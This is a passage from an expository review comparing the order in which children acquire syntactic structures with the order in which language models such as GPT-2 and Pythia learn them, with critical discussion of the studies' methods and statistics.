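Brown's morphemes are mostly endings and small words. The most detailed proposal for whole sentence structures comes from a 2021 study of Hebrew by Naama Friedmann, Adriana Belletti and Luigi Rizzi. They used one speech sample from each of 56 children aged about 18 months to 6 years. Evanson and colleagues, who later compared GPT-2 with these children, report 54 children aged 18 to 71 months and count 11 structures.

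Friedmann and colleagues treated a structure as acquired if it occurred at least once in a child's sample. They then looked for a Guttman scale, a pattern in which anyone who has a later item also has all the earlier ones. A child who can count to 100 can also count to 10, for example, but the reverse need not hold. The samples fell into four groups:

| Structures in the sample | Children |
|---|---|
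| None of those studied | 6 |
| Simple clauses, such as "The boy fell" | 7 |
| Also wh-questions, such as "What are you doing?" | 9 |
| Also relative clauses, embedded clauses or topicalized sentences | 34 |

Only one child broke the pattern, using relative and embedded clauses but no wh-questions. Age was a poor guide to a child's stage. One child had reached the second stage at 18 months, and another was still in the first at 26 months. Nearly all the children used wh-questions from about 2 years 5 months. The structures of the third stage first appeared at around that age, but became widespread only between 3 years 3 months and 4 years.

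Friedmann and colleagues explain the order by proposing that the child's syntactic tree grows from the bottom up. Linguists draw a sentence as a tree whose lower part holds the verb, its subject and object, and the markers of tense and agreement. The upper part has positions for words at the beginning of the sentence, stacked in a fixed order. Question words such as "what" go in a low position in the upper part, while topics and the word for "that" go in higher positions. The child has only the lower part of the tree in the first stage, gains the bottom of the upper part in the second, and has the whole tree in the third.

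The theory predicts that children start to use "why" later than other question words, along with relative clauses. In Hebrew, a topic comes before "who" but after "why", which suggests that "why" has a higher position in the syntactic tree. All 17 children who asked "why" had reached the third stage. They were half of the children in that stage, so if the nine children in the second stage had been equally likely to ask it, the chance that none of them did would have been about 1 in 500. But "why" also requires some understanding of causes and reasons, which could delay it regardless of its position in the tree.

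A more general problem is that rare structures can be missing from a sample by chance. Suppose that every child knew every structure and used a wh-question in one utterance out of 10 and a relative clause in one out of 200. The samples from children older than about 2 years 5 months averaged 151 utterances. The chance that such a sample contains no relative clause would be

(1 - 1/200)¹⁵¹ ≈ 47%

while the chance that it contains no wh-question would be almost zero. Nearly half the children would seem to be in the second stage and the rest in the third. Hardly any would use relative clauses without wh-questions, so the data would form a Guttman scale even though the children all knew the same grammar.

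Two other kinds of evidence make this unlikely to be the full explanation. In a repetition task, 60 other children, aged 2 years 2 months to 3 years 10 months, tried to repeat the same 80 sentences. No child repeated relative clauses and topicalized sentences reliably without also managing simple clauses. The task did not include wh-questions, so it does not test the middle stage. The best evidence for that stage comes from two children whom researchers recorded 114 and 79 times between the ages of about 19 months and 3 years. Both asked questions before they used relative clauses, embedded clauses or "why".

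### How the method sets the age

Spontaneous speech shows what a child can say only when the child has a reason to say it, so researchers also elicit speech. In 1958, Jean Berko showed children a picture of an invented creature called a "wug", then a picture of two, and asked them to complete the sentence "There are two...". Ambridge (2024), in the encyclopedia article *Language Acquisition*, reports that 97% of children aged five or over said "wugs", compared with 76% of younger children. In both age groups, only 30% to 40% gave the right plural for harder words such as "gutch". The age at which children learn even the English plural therefore depends on the noun.

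Comprehension tests usually give earlier ages than production tests, because the child does not have to build a sentence. In act-out tasks, children use toys to show what a sentence means. In looking-time tasks, they hear a sentence with an invented verb, such as "The duck is meeking the bunny", while one screen shows the duck acting on the bunny and another shows the reverse. Ambridge explains that children generally cannot produce such sentences with new verbs until around their third birthday. Act-out tasks give a similar age, but some looking-time studies found that children look at the matching screen before their second birthday.

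Researchers can also ask children directly whether a sentence sounds right. This method is closest to how linguists test adults, but children answer reliably only at a later age, because they have to judge the sentence's form and ignore whether it is true or sensible.

Filler-gap dependencies show how much the choice of method matters.

| Evidence | Age |
|---|---|
| Looks at the right answer to "Which dog did the cat bump?" | About 15 months |
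| Listens longer to grammatical questions | 18 months |
| Begins to produce wh-questions | About 20 months |
| Understands the limits on filler-gap dependencies | About 3 to 5 years |
| May still double the question word in long questions | Past 5 years |

Infants may not need syntax to produce the earliest of these results. An infant who knows that the cat did the bumping can look for the dog that got bumped without linking "which dog" to the position after the verb. In *Eighteen-month-old infants represent nonlocal syntactic dependencies*, Perkins and Lidz (2021) therefore designed a test that does not depend on meaning. They measured how long infants kept looking at a screen of moving abstract shapes while hearing sentences.

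| | With an object after the verb | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | A dog! The cat should hug him. | *A dog! The cat should hug. |
| Question | *Which dog should the cat hug him? | Which dog should the cat hug? |

The asterisks mark ungrammatical sentences. An infant who knows only that "hug" needs an object should prefer the left-hand sentence in both rows. An infant who also knows that "which dog" can be that object should prefer the right-hand sentence for questions.

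The 18-month-olds switched preference between statements and questions. Over the whole experiment, they listened on average 17 seconds longer to statements with an object than to those without, and 9 seconds longer to questions without an object than to those with one. Groups aged 14, 15 and 17 months showed no preference. Perkins and Lidz suggest that infants learn the dependency between 17 and 18 months, but acknowledge that the younger groups' results could have other causes. Because those infants did not reliably prefer even the complete statements, the test failed to detect that they knew "hug" needs an object, and it provides little evidence about whether they understood the questions.

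In each group of 32 infants, 16 heard statements and 16 heard questions, so the age of 18 months is a result for the group. Individual children may learn the dependency earlier or later.

Studies using other methods have found simpler abilities at even younger ages. *Precursors to Natural Grammar Learning* reports that 4-month-olds from German-speaking families could detect dependencies between separated elements in an unfamiliar language. The analysis included only 34 of the 74 infants tested, mainly because many of the others did not complete enough usable trials. An infant could detect such a dependency without knowing anything about verbs, by noticing that two sounds tend to occur together, as "is" and "-ing" do in "is digging".

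The later ages reflect harder tasks. According to studies cited by Desai and Nair, children understand the limits on filler-gap dependencies, such as islands, at about 3 to 5 years. When a question word comes from an embedded clause, some children repeat it partway through the question. *Undercompression errors as evidence for conceptual primitives* quotes a child aged 4 years 9 months who asked "Who do you think who Grover wants to hug?" Such a child evidently links the question word to a distant gap but does not yet form the question as adults do.

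### "Goed" and "comed"

Errors such as "goed", which researchers call overregularizations, show that children do more than repeat what they hear, because adults almost never say these forms. English has about 180 irregular verbs that allow such errors. Correction seems to have little effect. *Overregularization* (Marcus, Ullman and colleagues, 1990) reproduces a conversation in which a child says that her teacher "holded" some baby rabbits. The adult twice asks a question containing "held", but the child keeps saying "holded".

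These errors are much rarer than their fame suggests. The same research group's full study, *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), covered 11,521 irregular past-tense forms in the speech of 83 children. For each child, the researchers calculated

rate = overregularized forms / (overregularized forms + correct irregular forms)

The median rate of overregularization errors, such as "comed" for "came", was 2.5%. The errors began after a long period of correct use and continued at a low rate from age two into the school years. Children who said "comed" also still said "came". Accuracy does follow a U-shape, but usually a shallow one, falling from near 100% to the high nineties.

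However, an average error rate can hide a larger drop in accuracy for some verbs. If a child makes no errors in 900 uses of common irregular verbs and 25 errors in 100 uses of rarer ones, the overall error rate is 2.5%, but the rate for the rarer verbs is 25%. *More overregularizations after all* (2000) makes a related objection and finds evidence of substantial periods of overregularization in three children, Adam, Sarah and Abe. Abe's rate was much higher than the other two children's.

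To explain the errors, Marcus and colleagues propose that children memorise irregular forms and also learn a rule that adds "-ed" to any verb. Remembering "held" blocks the rule, but if the child fails to retrieve it in time, the rule produces "holded". Once the child applies the rule reliably,

rate of overregularization ≈ 1 - probability of retrieving the irregular form

A median of 2.5% would then mean that retrieval succeeds about 97.5% of the time. The account also fits the timing of the errors, which begin when children stop saying things like "Yesterday I walk". This suggests that they have just learned the rule. Children also make fewer errors on irregular forms that their parents use often, which is expected if repetition strengthens memory.

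Other researchers think a single network without an explicit rule could produce the same errors as it learns more regular verbs. *Overregularization in language acquisition* found no link between the errors and growth in the number or proportion of regular verbs, which counts against that explanation. The finding does not rule out every network without an explicit rule. Ambridge writes that the wider debate petered out with both sides claiming victory.

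### Growing structure, frequency and stored phrases

Three explanations of the order of acquisition make different predictions, although researchers often combine them.

| Prediction about | Growing structure | Frequency | Item-by-item learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first structures | Those low in the tree | Those that children hear most | Those that fit familiar phrases |
| Different words in one structure | Become possible together | Common words come first | Words in stored phrases come first |
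| Children who hear different speech | Follow the same order | May follow different orders | May differ in order and in errors |

**Growing structure.** On this account, the syntactic tree matures on a biological schedule that runs faster in some children than in others. Belletti (2025) restates the central prediction that children typically do not produce structures from a higher stage before they have mastered the lower ones. The theory can explain why topicalized sentences, "why" questions and embedded clauses appear together in Hebrew even though they have little else in common. Friedmann and colleagues expect the same stages in comprehension. The early sensitivity to filler-gap dependencies that Desai and Nair describe may be a problem for this prediction, because some of the studies they cite used relative clauses, which belong to the third stage. The problem is serious only if the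 infants in those studies relied on syntax instead of a shortcut.

Other languages provide a stronger test. Bosch (2025) notes that data from Brazilian Portuguese also support the theory, but she argues that topics appear late only in certain languages, and that this depends on how complex a language's topics are, not on maturation. Desai and Nair mention a corpus study of several languages in which children used topicalization at around age 2. In *Not all complementisers are late* (2023), Bosch uses evidence from Catalan and Spanish to make a similar argument about words like "that", which the theory places at the top of the tree.

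**Frequency.** The order in which children acquire Brown's morphemes is poor evidence for this explanation, but frequency does predict which irregular verbs children get wrong. These findings are compatible because "came" and "held" require the same grammar and differ in little besides frequency, while "the" and "-ing" differ in many other ways that can outweigh frequency. Frequency also affects how children interpret sentences. In Serbian and Croatian, noun endings show who did what to whom, so the object can come first, but Ambridge reports that children often ignore the endings and assume the usual subject-first order.

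Relative clauses let us compare the effects of frequency and structure more directly. Until about age 6, children have trouble with sentences in which a full noun phrase moves past another one, as in "the boy that the chef cooked for". Yet some children produce relative clauses with a pronoun subject, such as "another form that I want", before they are three. A structural account attributes the difficulty to the noun phrase in between, here "the chef". A frequency account predicts that when the subject of a relative clause is a person or animal, the clause is easier if it describes a thing than if it describes another person or animal, because the first combination is more common. *The Peaceful Co-existence of Input Frequency and Structural Intervention Effects* tested both accounts with German-speaking children aged 3 to 5 and argues that frequency and structure both play a role.

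The exemplar-first account, which Jian and Manning tested on GPT-2, holds that children learn syntax item by item. From stored phrases such as "I'm kicking it" and "I'm eating it", they form a pattern with a slot, "I'm [ACTION]ing it", and later a general pattern for subjects, verbs and objects. The account predicts that children's errors will often be pieces of sentences they have heard. "He like cake" could come from "Does he like cake?", and "What he is eating?" could combine "what" with the stored phrase "he is eating". Linguists who think that children learn general rules early explain the same errors as occasional failures to apply a rule, so the errors alone don't show which account is right.

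Invented verbs are more informative, because a child cannot have stored a phrase containing one. As the item-by-item account predicts, children under three generally fail to use them in new sentences unless they have a suitable pattern, such as "he's [ACTION]ing it". But the account does not easily explain the looking-time studies, in which children under two understood who was "meeking" whom. Ambridge concludes that a theory of word order must explain both results. Children may have a general expectation about word order before they can use it to build sentences, and may rely on familiar phrases when they speak.

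## Comparing the order in models with the order in children

Friedmann and colleagues' three stages (simple clauses, then wh-questions, then relative clauses) can be tested on language models as well as children. Evanson and colleagues did this with GPT-2 and found the children's order in 46 of 48 training runs. The result is not decisive, because the comparison covers only three structures and a shortcut could explain the models' success on at least one of them.

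### Forty-eight runs of GPT-2

Evanson and colleagues trained 48 GPT-2 models, each with 12 layers, that differed only in their random seeds. They trained each model for ten epochs on WikiText-103, which contains 181 megabytes of Wikipedia articles, and scored it every 100 steps on 96 tests from BLiMP, Zorro and BIG-Bench. By the end of training, all the models were above chance on 64 of the tests. A larger GPT-2 that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text was above chance on 93, so few of the tests are too hard for this type of model.

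They ranked the 64 tests in each run by acquisition time, measured as when accuracy reached 90% of its final value, and correlated the rankings of every pair of runs. The average correlation was 0.743. None of 1,000 random shuffles of the ranks gave an average that high, so the order depends only partly on the seed.

To compare the models with children, Evanson and colleagues needed tests that matched the structures in Friedmann's speech samples. They found good matches for only three of the 11 structures, one from each stage.

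| Stage | What counted for children | What counted for models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saying a simple clause | Preferring the right verb form in a simple sentence |
| 2 | Asking a wh-question | Preferring the right verb form in a question |
| 3 | Using a relative clause | Preferring the right verb form after an object relative clause |

A model passed a test when its accuracy rose above 55%. In 46 runs, the models passed the three tests in the same order as the children's stages.

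### How much the match proves

Three tests can come in six orders. Evanson and colleagues therefore put the probability of a chance match in 46 runs at

(1/6)⁴⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻³⁶

This would be reasonable if the runs were independent, but they share a design, a training text and a set of test sentences, and the correlation of 0.743 shows that they tend to learn in the same order. If the runs were exact copies, all of them would match whenever one did, and the probability would be one in six however many runs there were.

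The formula for the design effect, which corrects for related test items, gives a rough idea of how close the real runs come to this extreme. With 0.743 as the correlation within one group of 48,

design effect = 1 + 0.743 × 47 ≈ 35.9

so the 48 runs provide about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. A correlation between rankings is not quite what the formula requires, but the odds of a chance match are clearly much closer to one in six than to one in 10³⁶.

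More seeds would not help much, but more structures would. Friedmann's first stage has three structures and the other two have four each. If a model learned all 11 in the order of the stages, with any order allowed within a stage, the probability of a chance match would be

(3! × 4! × 4!) / 11! = 1 / 11,550

even with a single run.

A match beyond chance could still have an uninteresting cause. In a simple sentence, the subject is usually next to its verb, while an object relative clause puts another noun and verb between them. Any learner that starts with short word sequences would probably find the first test easier than the third. Evanson and colleagues leave open whether complexity or frequency produced the order. Frequency is a less obvious explanation for the last two tests, because encyclopedia articles contain many relative clauses and few questions.

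The two sets of scores also measure different abilities. English-speaking children begin asking wh-questions at about 20 months, when they still leave out most word endings. If researchers judged these children by verb agreement, as they judged the models, the children would seem unable to form questions. The children in Friedmann's study spoke Hebrew, so even their verb agreement would not have been directly comparable with the models' agreement in English.

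The match between the models' order and children's also depends on the threshold for counting a test as learned. When the threshold is 90% of final accuracy, agreement in simple sentences is among the last tests the models learn.

### Relative clauses without syntax

In "The boy that the girls know sings", the subject "boy" is singular and the attractor "girls" is plural. Evanson and colleagues separated such incongruent sentences from congruent ones, in which the subject and the attractor have the same number. The models never rose above chance on incongruent sentences with a clause between subject and verb. The researchers concluded that a shortcut explains the models' overall success on the third stage.

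One possible shortcut is to count the singular and plural nouns before the verb. Suppose a model that does this is right on 90% of the congruent pairs and has to guess on the incongruent ones. If both kinds are equally common, its accuracy is

(90% + 50%) / 2 = 70%

which is well above the 55% threshold, although the model doesn't distinguish the subject from any other noun.

The evidence for the second stage is also weak. Evanson and colleagues could not divide the question test in this way, so they substituted sentences like "The cat of the lady is hungry". The models barely reached chance on the incongruent ones. Evanson and colleagues still conclude that the models learned syntax for the first two stages, but only the conclusion about simple sentences has good support. The larger GPT-2 scored above 75% on the incongruent sentences, so more training or a larger model can overcome the problem,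 but the study does not show when in GPT-2's training that happened.

The models' early bias toward plural verbs also makes their order harder to interpret. They overcame the bias in simple sentences, but it lasted throughout training in the tests for the other two stages. The order may therefore partly reflect how easily other cues could outweigh this bias.

### Whether structures improve together or in sequence

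Evanson and colleagues also asked whether GPT-2 has to finish learning simple structures before it starts on complex ones (sequential learning) or improves on all structures from the start, at different speeds (parallel learning). They divided the 64 tests into early, middle and late groups and found that accuracy on 95% of the tests was rising within the first 300 steps. They concluded that learning is parallel.

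Jian and Manning concluded the opposite after measuring how much GPT-2's predictions diverged between contexts. The divergences for transitivity, verb classes and relative clauses stayed close to zero until each began to rise at a separate point in training, in the same order in three runs. Jian and Manning point out that they measured predictions about a verb's arguments directly, while Evanson and colleagues used verb agreement as a proxy for knowledge of each structure.

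Part of the disagreement comes from the time scale. The first 300 steps in Evanson and colleagues' runs cover about 2.5 million tokens. If the model that Jian and Manning used processed half a million tokens per step, it reached that point after five steps. Improvements this early are more likely to come from learning word frequencies than from learning relative clauses, but the two can't be distinguished by accuracy alone. Accuracy in the late group initially fell, which Evanson and colleagues attribute to the plural bias.

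The divergence can also mislead in the other direction, by making parallel learning look sequential. Suppose a model begins to learn two structures at step 0, and each requires it to predict the next word with different probabilities in two contexts. The difference in probability grows by 12 percentage points every 100 steps for one structure and every 1,000 steps for the other. If there are only two possible next words, a difference of 12 points gives a divergence of about 0.01, the cutoff that Jian and Manning used for relative clauses. The measured onsets would be step 100 and step 1,000. At step 100, the divergence for the slower structure would be only about 0.0001, so its curve would look flat even though learning had begun.

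The two conclusions also rest on different definitions. In Jian and Manning's GPT-2 model, the difference between verbs like "give" and verbs like "walk" kept growing until step 3,000, well after the onsets for relative clauses. The model was therefore still learning about verb classes when it started on relative clauses, so its learning was not sequential in Evanson and colleagues' sense. Staggered starts with a long overlap would fit most of the evidence from both studies.

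Children's speech samples show whether a child used a structure, but not how far the child had progressed towards using it. They therefore can't settle whether children learn structures in parallel or in sequence. Evanson and colleagues point out that parallel and sequential learners can cross a given threshold at the same times.

### Predictability and the stages of Italian

Rossi, Formichi and colleagues (2025), in *Acquisition in Babies and Machines*, measured how well Italian models predict sentences from each stage, rather than measuring verb agreement. They wrote 8,900 grammatical sentences of 17 types and used them to compare Friedmann's theory with the neo-emergentist theory that Bosch and others defend, in which children start with broad categories and gradually divide them. The neo-emergentist theory allows wh-questions in the first stage, together with simple clauses.

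If the models resembled children, sentences from later stages should have higher perplexity. The averages for Friedmann's stages fit this prediction.

| Model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeTS-3M, trained on 3 million tokens of child-directed speech | 33.8 | 61.6 | 65.1 |
| Small GPT-2 baseline for Italian | 37.3 | 48.4 | 55.2 |
| GePpeTto, 117 million parameters | 40.6 | 50.5 | 56.5 |
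| Minerva, 7 billion parameters | 32.3 | 41.4 | 48.5 |

In regressions that controlled for sentence length, Friedmann's stages helped explain the scores of all four models, while the two neo-emergentist stages helped explain none of them. The evidence for GePpeTto is weaker than the paper reports, because its test statistic of 9.16 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01, not one below 0.0001. The comparison may also favour Friedmann's theory, because the neo-emergentist theory has no ordered list of sentence types and Rossi and colleagues had to adapt Friedmann's list to it.

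How hard the models found some sentence types doesn't match the stage at which children learn them. "Why" questions come late in children, but all four models predicted them easily, with a perplexity of about 30. Transitive clauses come early in children but had a higher perplexity, about 52. A child may need some understanding of causes to ask "why", whereas a model only needs to learn which words tend to follow it.

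More importantly, perplexity doesn't show when a model learned a structure, and without minimal pairs, high perplexity may come entirely from something other than syntax. Minerva shows the same pattern as the other models after training on far more text than any child hears. Presumably it learned simple relative clauses long ago, but their perplexity is still higher.

Rossi and colleagues followed only NeTS-3M through training. The gap between its perplexities for the second and third stages narrowed over the epochs but did not close, and the gap between the first and second stages remained the clearest. This is evidence of change within a single model, but perplexity still measures predictability.

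### "The" in Pythia and "a" in children

Researchers can compare the articles that models and children produce. La Fiandra and colleagues annotated speech from four English-speaking children, starting at about 18 months, and noted whether each place for an article had "the", "a" or nothing. They then gave 15 checkpoints of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model the same 100 lines of a parent's speech and annotated the articles in their continuations.

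The children used "a" more than "the" at first and often left the article out. At the earliest checkpoint, step 128, every article in Pythia's output was "the". Later, the children and the model moved towards using the two about equally often.

La Fiandra and colleagues suggest that Pythia follows word frequency, since "the" is about twice as common as "a" in English. For a child, "the" may be harder because it usually refers to something the listener can identify. They cite an experiment in which 19-month-olds, but not 14-month-olds, understood which of two balls a speaker meant by "the ball". They also note that children are trying to communicate, and a child who leaves out the article, as in "I want bottle", can still be understood. This reason for skipping a common word doesn't apply to a model that learns to predict the next word.

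These are plausible explanations of the children's speech, but the comparison with Pythia's first articles is weak. At step 128, the model mostly repeated "and the" and never used an article appropriately. It also produced almost no nouns, so it had little opportunity to omit a required article. Always choosing the most probable next token also exaggerated the model's preference for "the" over "a". If "the" were the most probable token at 6% and "a" had a probability of 3%, this method would choose "the" every time. Random sampling from the same probabilities would produce, on average, one "a" for every two uses of "the".

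A better comparison gives the model the same choice the child had. Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026), in *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*, did this with recordings of 12 children aged 2 to 3. They gave 45 models the conversation up to each place where a child had used an article with a noun, and measured the probabilities of "the" and "a" there.

One of their measures is overlap, the share of nouns that occur with both articles. If a noun occurs k times and the model gives "the" a probability of pᵢ at occurrence i, the chance that the noun gets both articles is

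1 - (p₁ × … × pₖ) - (1 - p₁) × … × (1 - pₖ)

If a noun takes one article with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, the chance that it appears with both in three occurrences is 1 - 0.512 - 0.008 = 0.48. Most nouns occur only a few times and tend to favour one article, so a low overlap (the share of nouns that appear with both articles) doesn't prove that a speaker has only memorised phrases. The children's overlap was 0.251, and a speaker who could freely combine articles and nouns would have had 0.242 under the same conditions.

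The other measure is how often speakers switch articles when they repeat a noun the other person has just used. If a mother offers to make "a gate", the child may answer that he has found "a gate", but other contexts require a switch from "a" to "the". Adults switched 21.5% of the time and children 22.6%. Some models trained on about 10 million words, comparable to the children's experience, matched the expected overlap but switched more than 43% of the time. They had learned that nouns can take both articles, but not when to use each one.

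Only two of the 45 models passed both tests, one trained on about 100 million words and the other on 30 billion. The exact number means little, however, because a model passed as long as its difference from the human benchmark was not statistically significant. One model passed the conversation test by switching in 23.9% of cases, while another failed with 24.7%. The rates above 43% differ much more clearly from the benchmark. The study tested only finished models, so it does not show whether models learn to combine articles freely before they learn to use them appropriately.

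Vázquez Martínez and Yang object to minimal pairs more generally because young children cannot reliably judge sentences, so there are no child scores to compare with the models'. They suggest looking at differences between languages instead. English-speaking children say things like "He eat cookies" for years, but Spanish-speaking children rarely make the equivalent mistake. English-speaking children also don't use subjects as adults do until about age 4, while Italian- and Mandarin-speaking children do so at about 2. If models trained on these languages showed the same differences in timing, the match would be harder to dismiss than a matching order in English alone.

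### What models generate early in training

A model can score well on minimal pairs before it can write acceptable sentences. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2026), in *Child-directed speech facilitates production, not comprehension, in BabyLMs*, trained five Llama-type models on 10 million words each and had them complete phrases from children's speech and from educational web pages. They used another language model to judge whether the completed sentences were acceptable. The table shows the results after three epochs.

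| Training text | Acceptable, phrases from children | Acceptable, phrases from web pages | BLiMP | Zorro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child-directed speech | 92.8% | 44.1% | 63.7% | 73.8% |
| Invented dialogues with children | 91.4% | 61.8% | 61.3% | 68.8% |
| BabyLM mixture | 80.9% | 37.5% | 67.4% | 81.0% |
| Short sentences from web pages | 59.9% | 38.2% | 61.9% | 68.7% |
| Educational web pages | 44.1% | 21.1% | 68.0% | 76.6% |

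The model trained on ordinary web pages scored highest on BLiMP but was the worst at completing sentences, even when the phrases came from the same kind of pages it was trained on. The difference was already visible after 10% of training. The model trained on child-directed speech completed "I like to play with my" with "toys", while the web model continued "be a few of the world". The web model began to produce acceptable sentences only after a full epoch.

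Sentence length must explain some of this gap. If every word has a 3% chance of introducing an error, 86% of five-word sentences will be error-free, but only 58% of 18-word sentences will be. Late in training, the web model wrote sentences of 15 to 20 words, while the model trained on child-directed speech wrote much shorter ones. But length can't be the only cause, because the model trained on short web sentences also wrote short sentences and still did much worse than the two trained on speech or dialogue for children.

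Bunzeck and Zarrieß show that one model can be ahead of another in production and behind it on minimal pairs. Friedmann's stages for children come from production, while Evanson and colleagues' dates for models come from minimal pairs, so the match between them could disappear if researchers scored both children and models by what they produce. Bunzeck and Zarrieß did not measure when models learned each structure, so their results don't show whether models produce simple clauses, questions and relative clauses in the same order as children.

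### Brown's order as a training schedule

Marcheva and colleagues also tested whether a model learns better if it has to acquire Brown's 14 morphemes in the children's order. They used a hidden Markov model, a simple statistical model that sorts words and endings into categories according to what comes before them. It learned from child-directed speech that introduced the morphemes one at a time, after an initial hint about each one's category.

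They compared 2,000 orders that respected Brown's stages with 2,000 that did not. The final log-likelihood, which is higher when the model predicts its text better, averaged -4.25 for Brown's stages and -4.64 for the others. The reported p-value is below 10⁻¹⁴⁰, but all the runs used the same text and learner, so it is little evidence that the result would hold for a different learner. The advantage depended on the hints. Without them, Brown's order scored -5.76, lower than its reverse (-5.72) and shuffled text (-5.66).

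Marcheva-Nash, Salhan and Sun (2026), in *A computational operationalisation of competing maturational theories of syntactic development*, did something similar with whole sentences. They gave a learner the rules of a grammar in stages and let it estimate how often each rule applies. One schedule followed Friedmann's stages, and the other followed a theory that children have early access to categories involved in conversation, such as interjections. The score for finding the right phrases averaged 80.6% with Friedmann's stages, 79.5% with the other schedule and 80.0% when all the rules were available from the start.

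The difference is small, and Marcheva-Nash and colleagues think it probably arose because the second schedule introduced most of the rules for verb phrases last. Both studies test whether imposing an order helps a learner. A learner that benefits from Brown's order might still acquire the morphemes in a completely different order when it learns from ordinary text.

### Repetition, written text and conversation

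Even with better tests, the models would learn under very different conditions from a child. Bazin and colleagues examined these conditions in studies connected with the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on no more words than a child might hear. Most of the models went through their text between three and ten times. A model that goes through 100 million words ten times trains on a billion words, while a child hears each conversation once. The organisers defended the repetition by arguing that people can remember earlier experiences and learn from them again. Bazin and colleagues reply that this assumes a lot about children's memory and that the organisers give no evidence for it.

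The objection applies to Evanson and colleagues' models too. But repetition can hurt a model as well as help it. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), a model trained on 10 million tokens of dialogue improved on Zorro until the third epoch and then got worse. So repetition can change when a model seems to acquire a structure and whether the preference lasts. Researchers could avoid most of the problem by comparing orders only within the first epoch.

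The choice of text is harder to correct because researchers disagree about what a realistic corpus would contain. Bazin and colleagues report that transcribed speech made up 58% of one official BabyLM corpus, but only about 19% of the training text of one winning model. Some written text is realistic, since parents read to their children. Words from a television presumably affect a child differently from words from a parent who is pointing at something, but the two look the same in a transcript.

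Bazin and colleagues also argue that if language models learned as children do, more realistic training text should make a clear difference to their grammar scores. Its effects have been mixed, so they conclude that models and children learn differently. The conclusion is probably right, but this argument for it is weak. They acknowledge that linguists disagree about how much children need child-directed speech, and cite a study of Tsimane children, who hear very little of it. Most of the scores they review come from fully trained models. Child-directed speech had a clear effect on early production in Bunzeck and Zarrieß's models, and in Padovani and colleagues' models it widened the gap between learning verb meanings and learning agreement.

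A model trained only on text learns without meaning or interaction, and this is probably the difference from children that matters most for the order of acquisition. Children talk about what they want and understand, which affects when they first ask "why" and which articles they leave out. The model has no comparable reason to use one structure before another. Where the orders differ, the cause may therefore have nothing to do with grammar.

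### Showing what is learnable

A model can be useful evidence without resembling a child in every respect. Jian and Manning describe language models as possible "existence proofs", an idea they take from Portelance and Jasbi. If a model learns a structure from text alone, the text contains enough information for at least one kind of learner. Such a result can refute a claim that learning is impossible without some innate knowledge of grammar, even if children learn in another way.

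A model's success refutes a claim about what children can learn from the language they hear only if the model trained on no more text than a child gets and learned the structure itself, not a shortcut. Bazin and colleagues find that current models don't meet this standard. The best model in their review scored 81% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. A GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored only 65% on a benchmark of the structures that linguists cite most often in this debate. They add that these failures don't prove that learning syntax requires innate grammatical knowledge.

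GPT-2 has no biological schedule of the kind that Friedmann and colleagues propose for children. If it learned simple clauses, then wh-questions, then relative clauses, it would show that this order can arise without such a schedule, so the order alone would not be evidence for one. The amount of training text would matter less here, because the claim is about the order of learning and not how quickly a child can learn.

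Evanson and colleagues' result cannot fully support this argument, because their models never learned to handle relative clauses when an attractor conflicted with the subject. Jian and Manning's GPT-2 model is a better example. Without a biological schedule, it learned to distinguish verbs that need an object from verbs that don't before it learned to distinguish relative clauses from other clauses. Jian and Manning note that this order fits theories in which complex structures depend on simpler ones, though frequency remains an alternative explanation.
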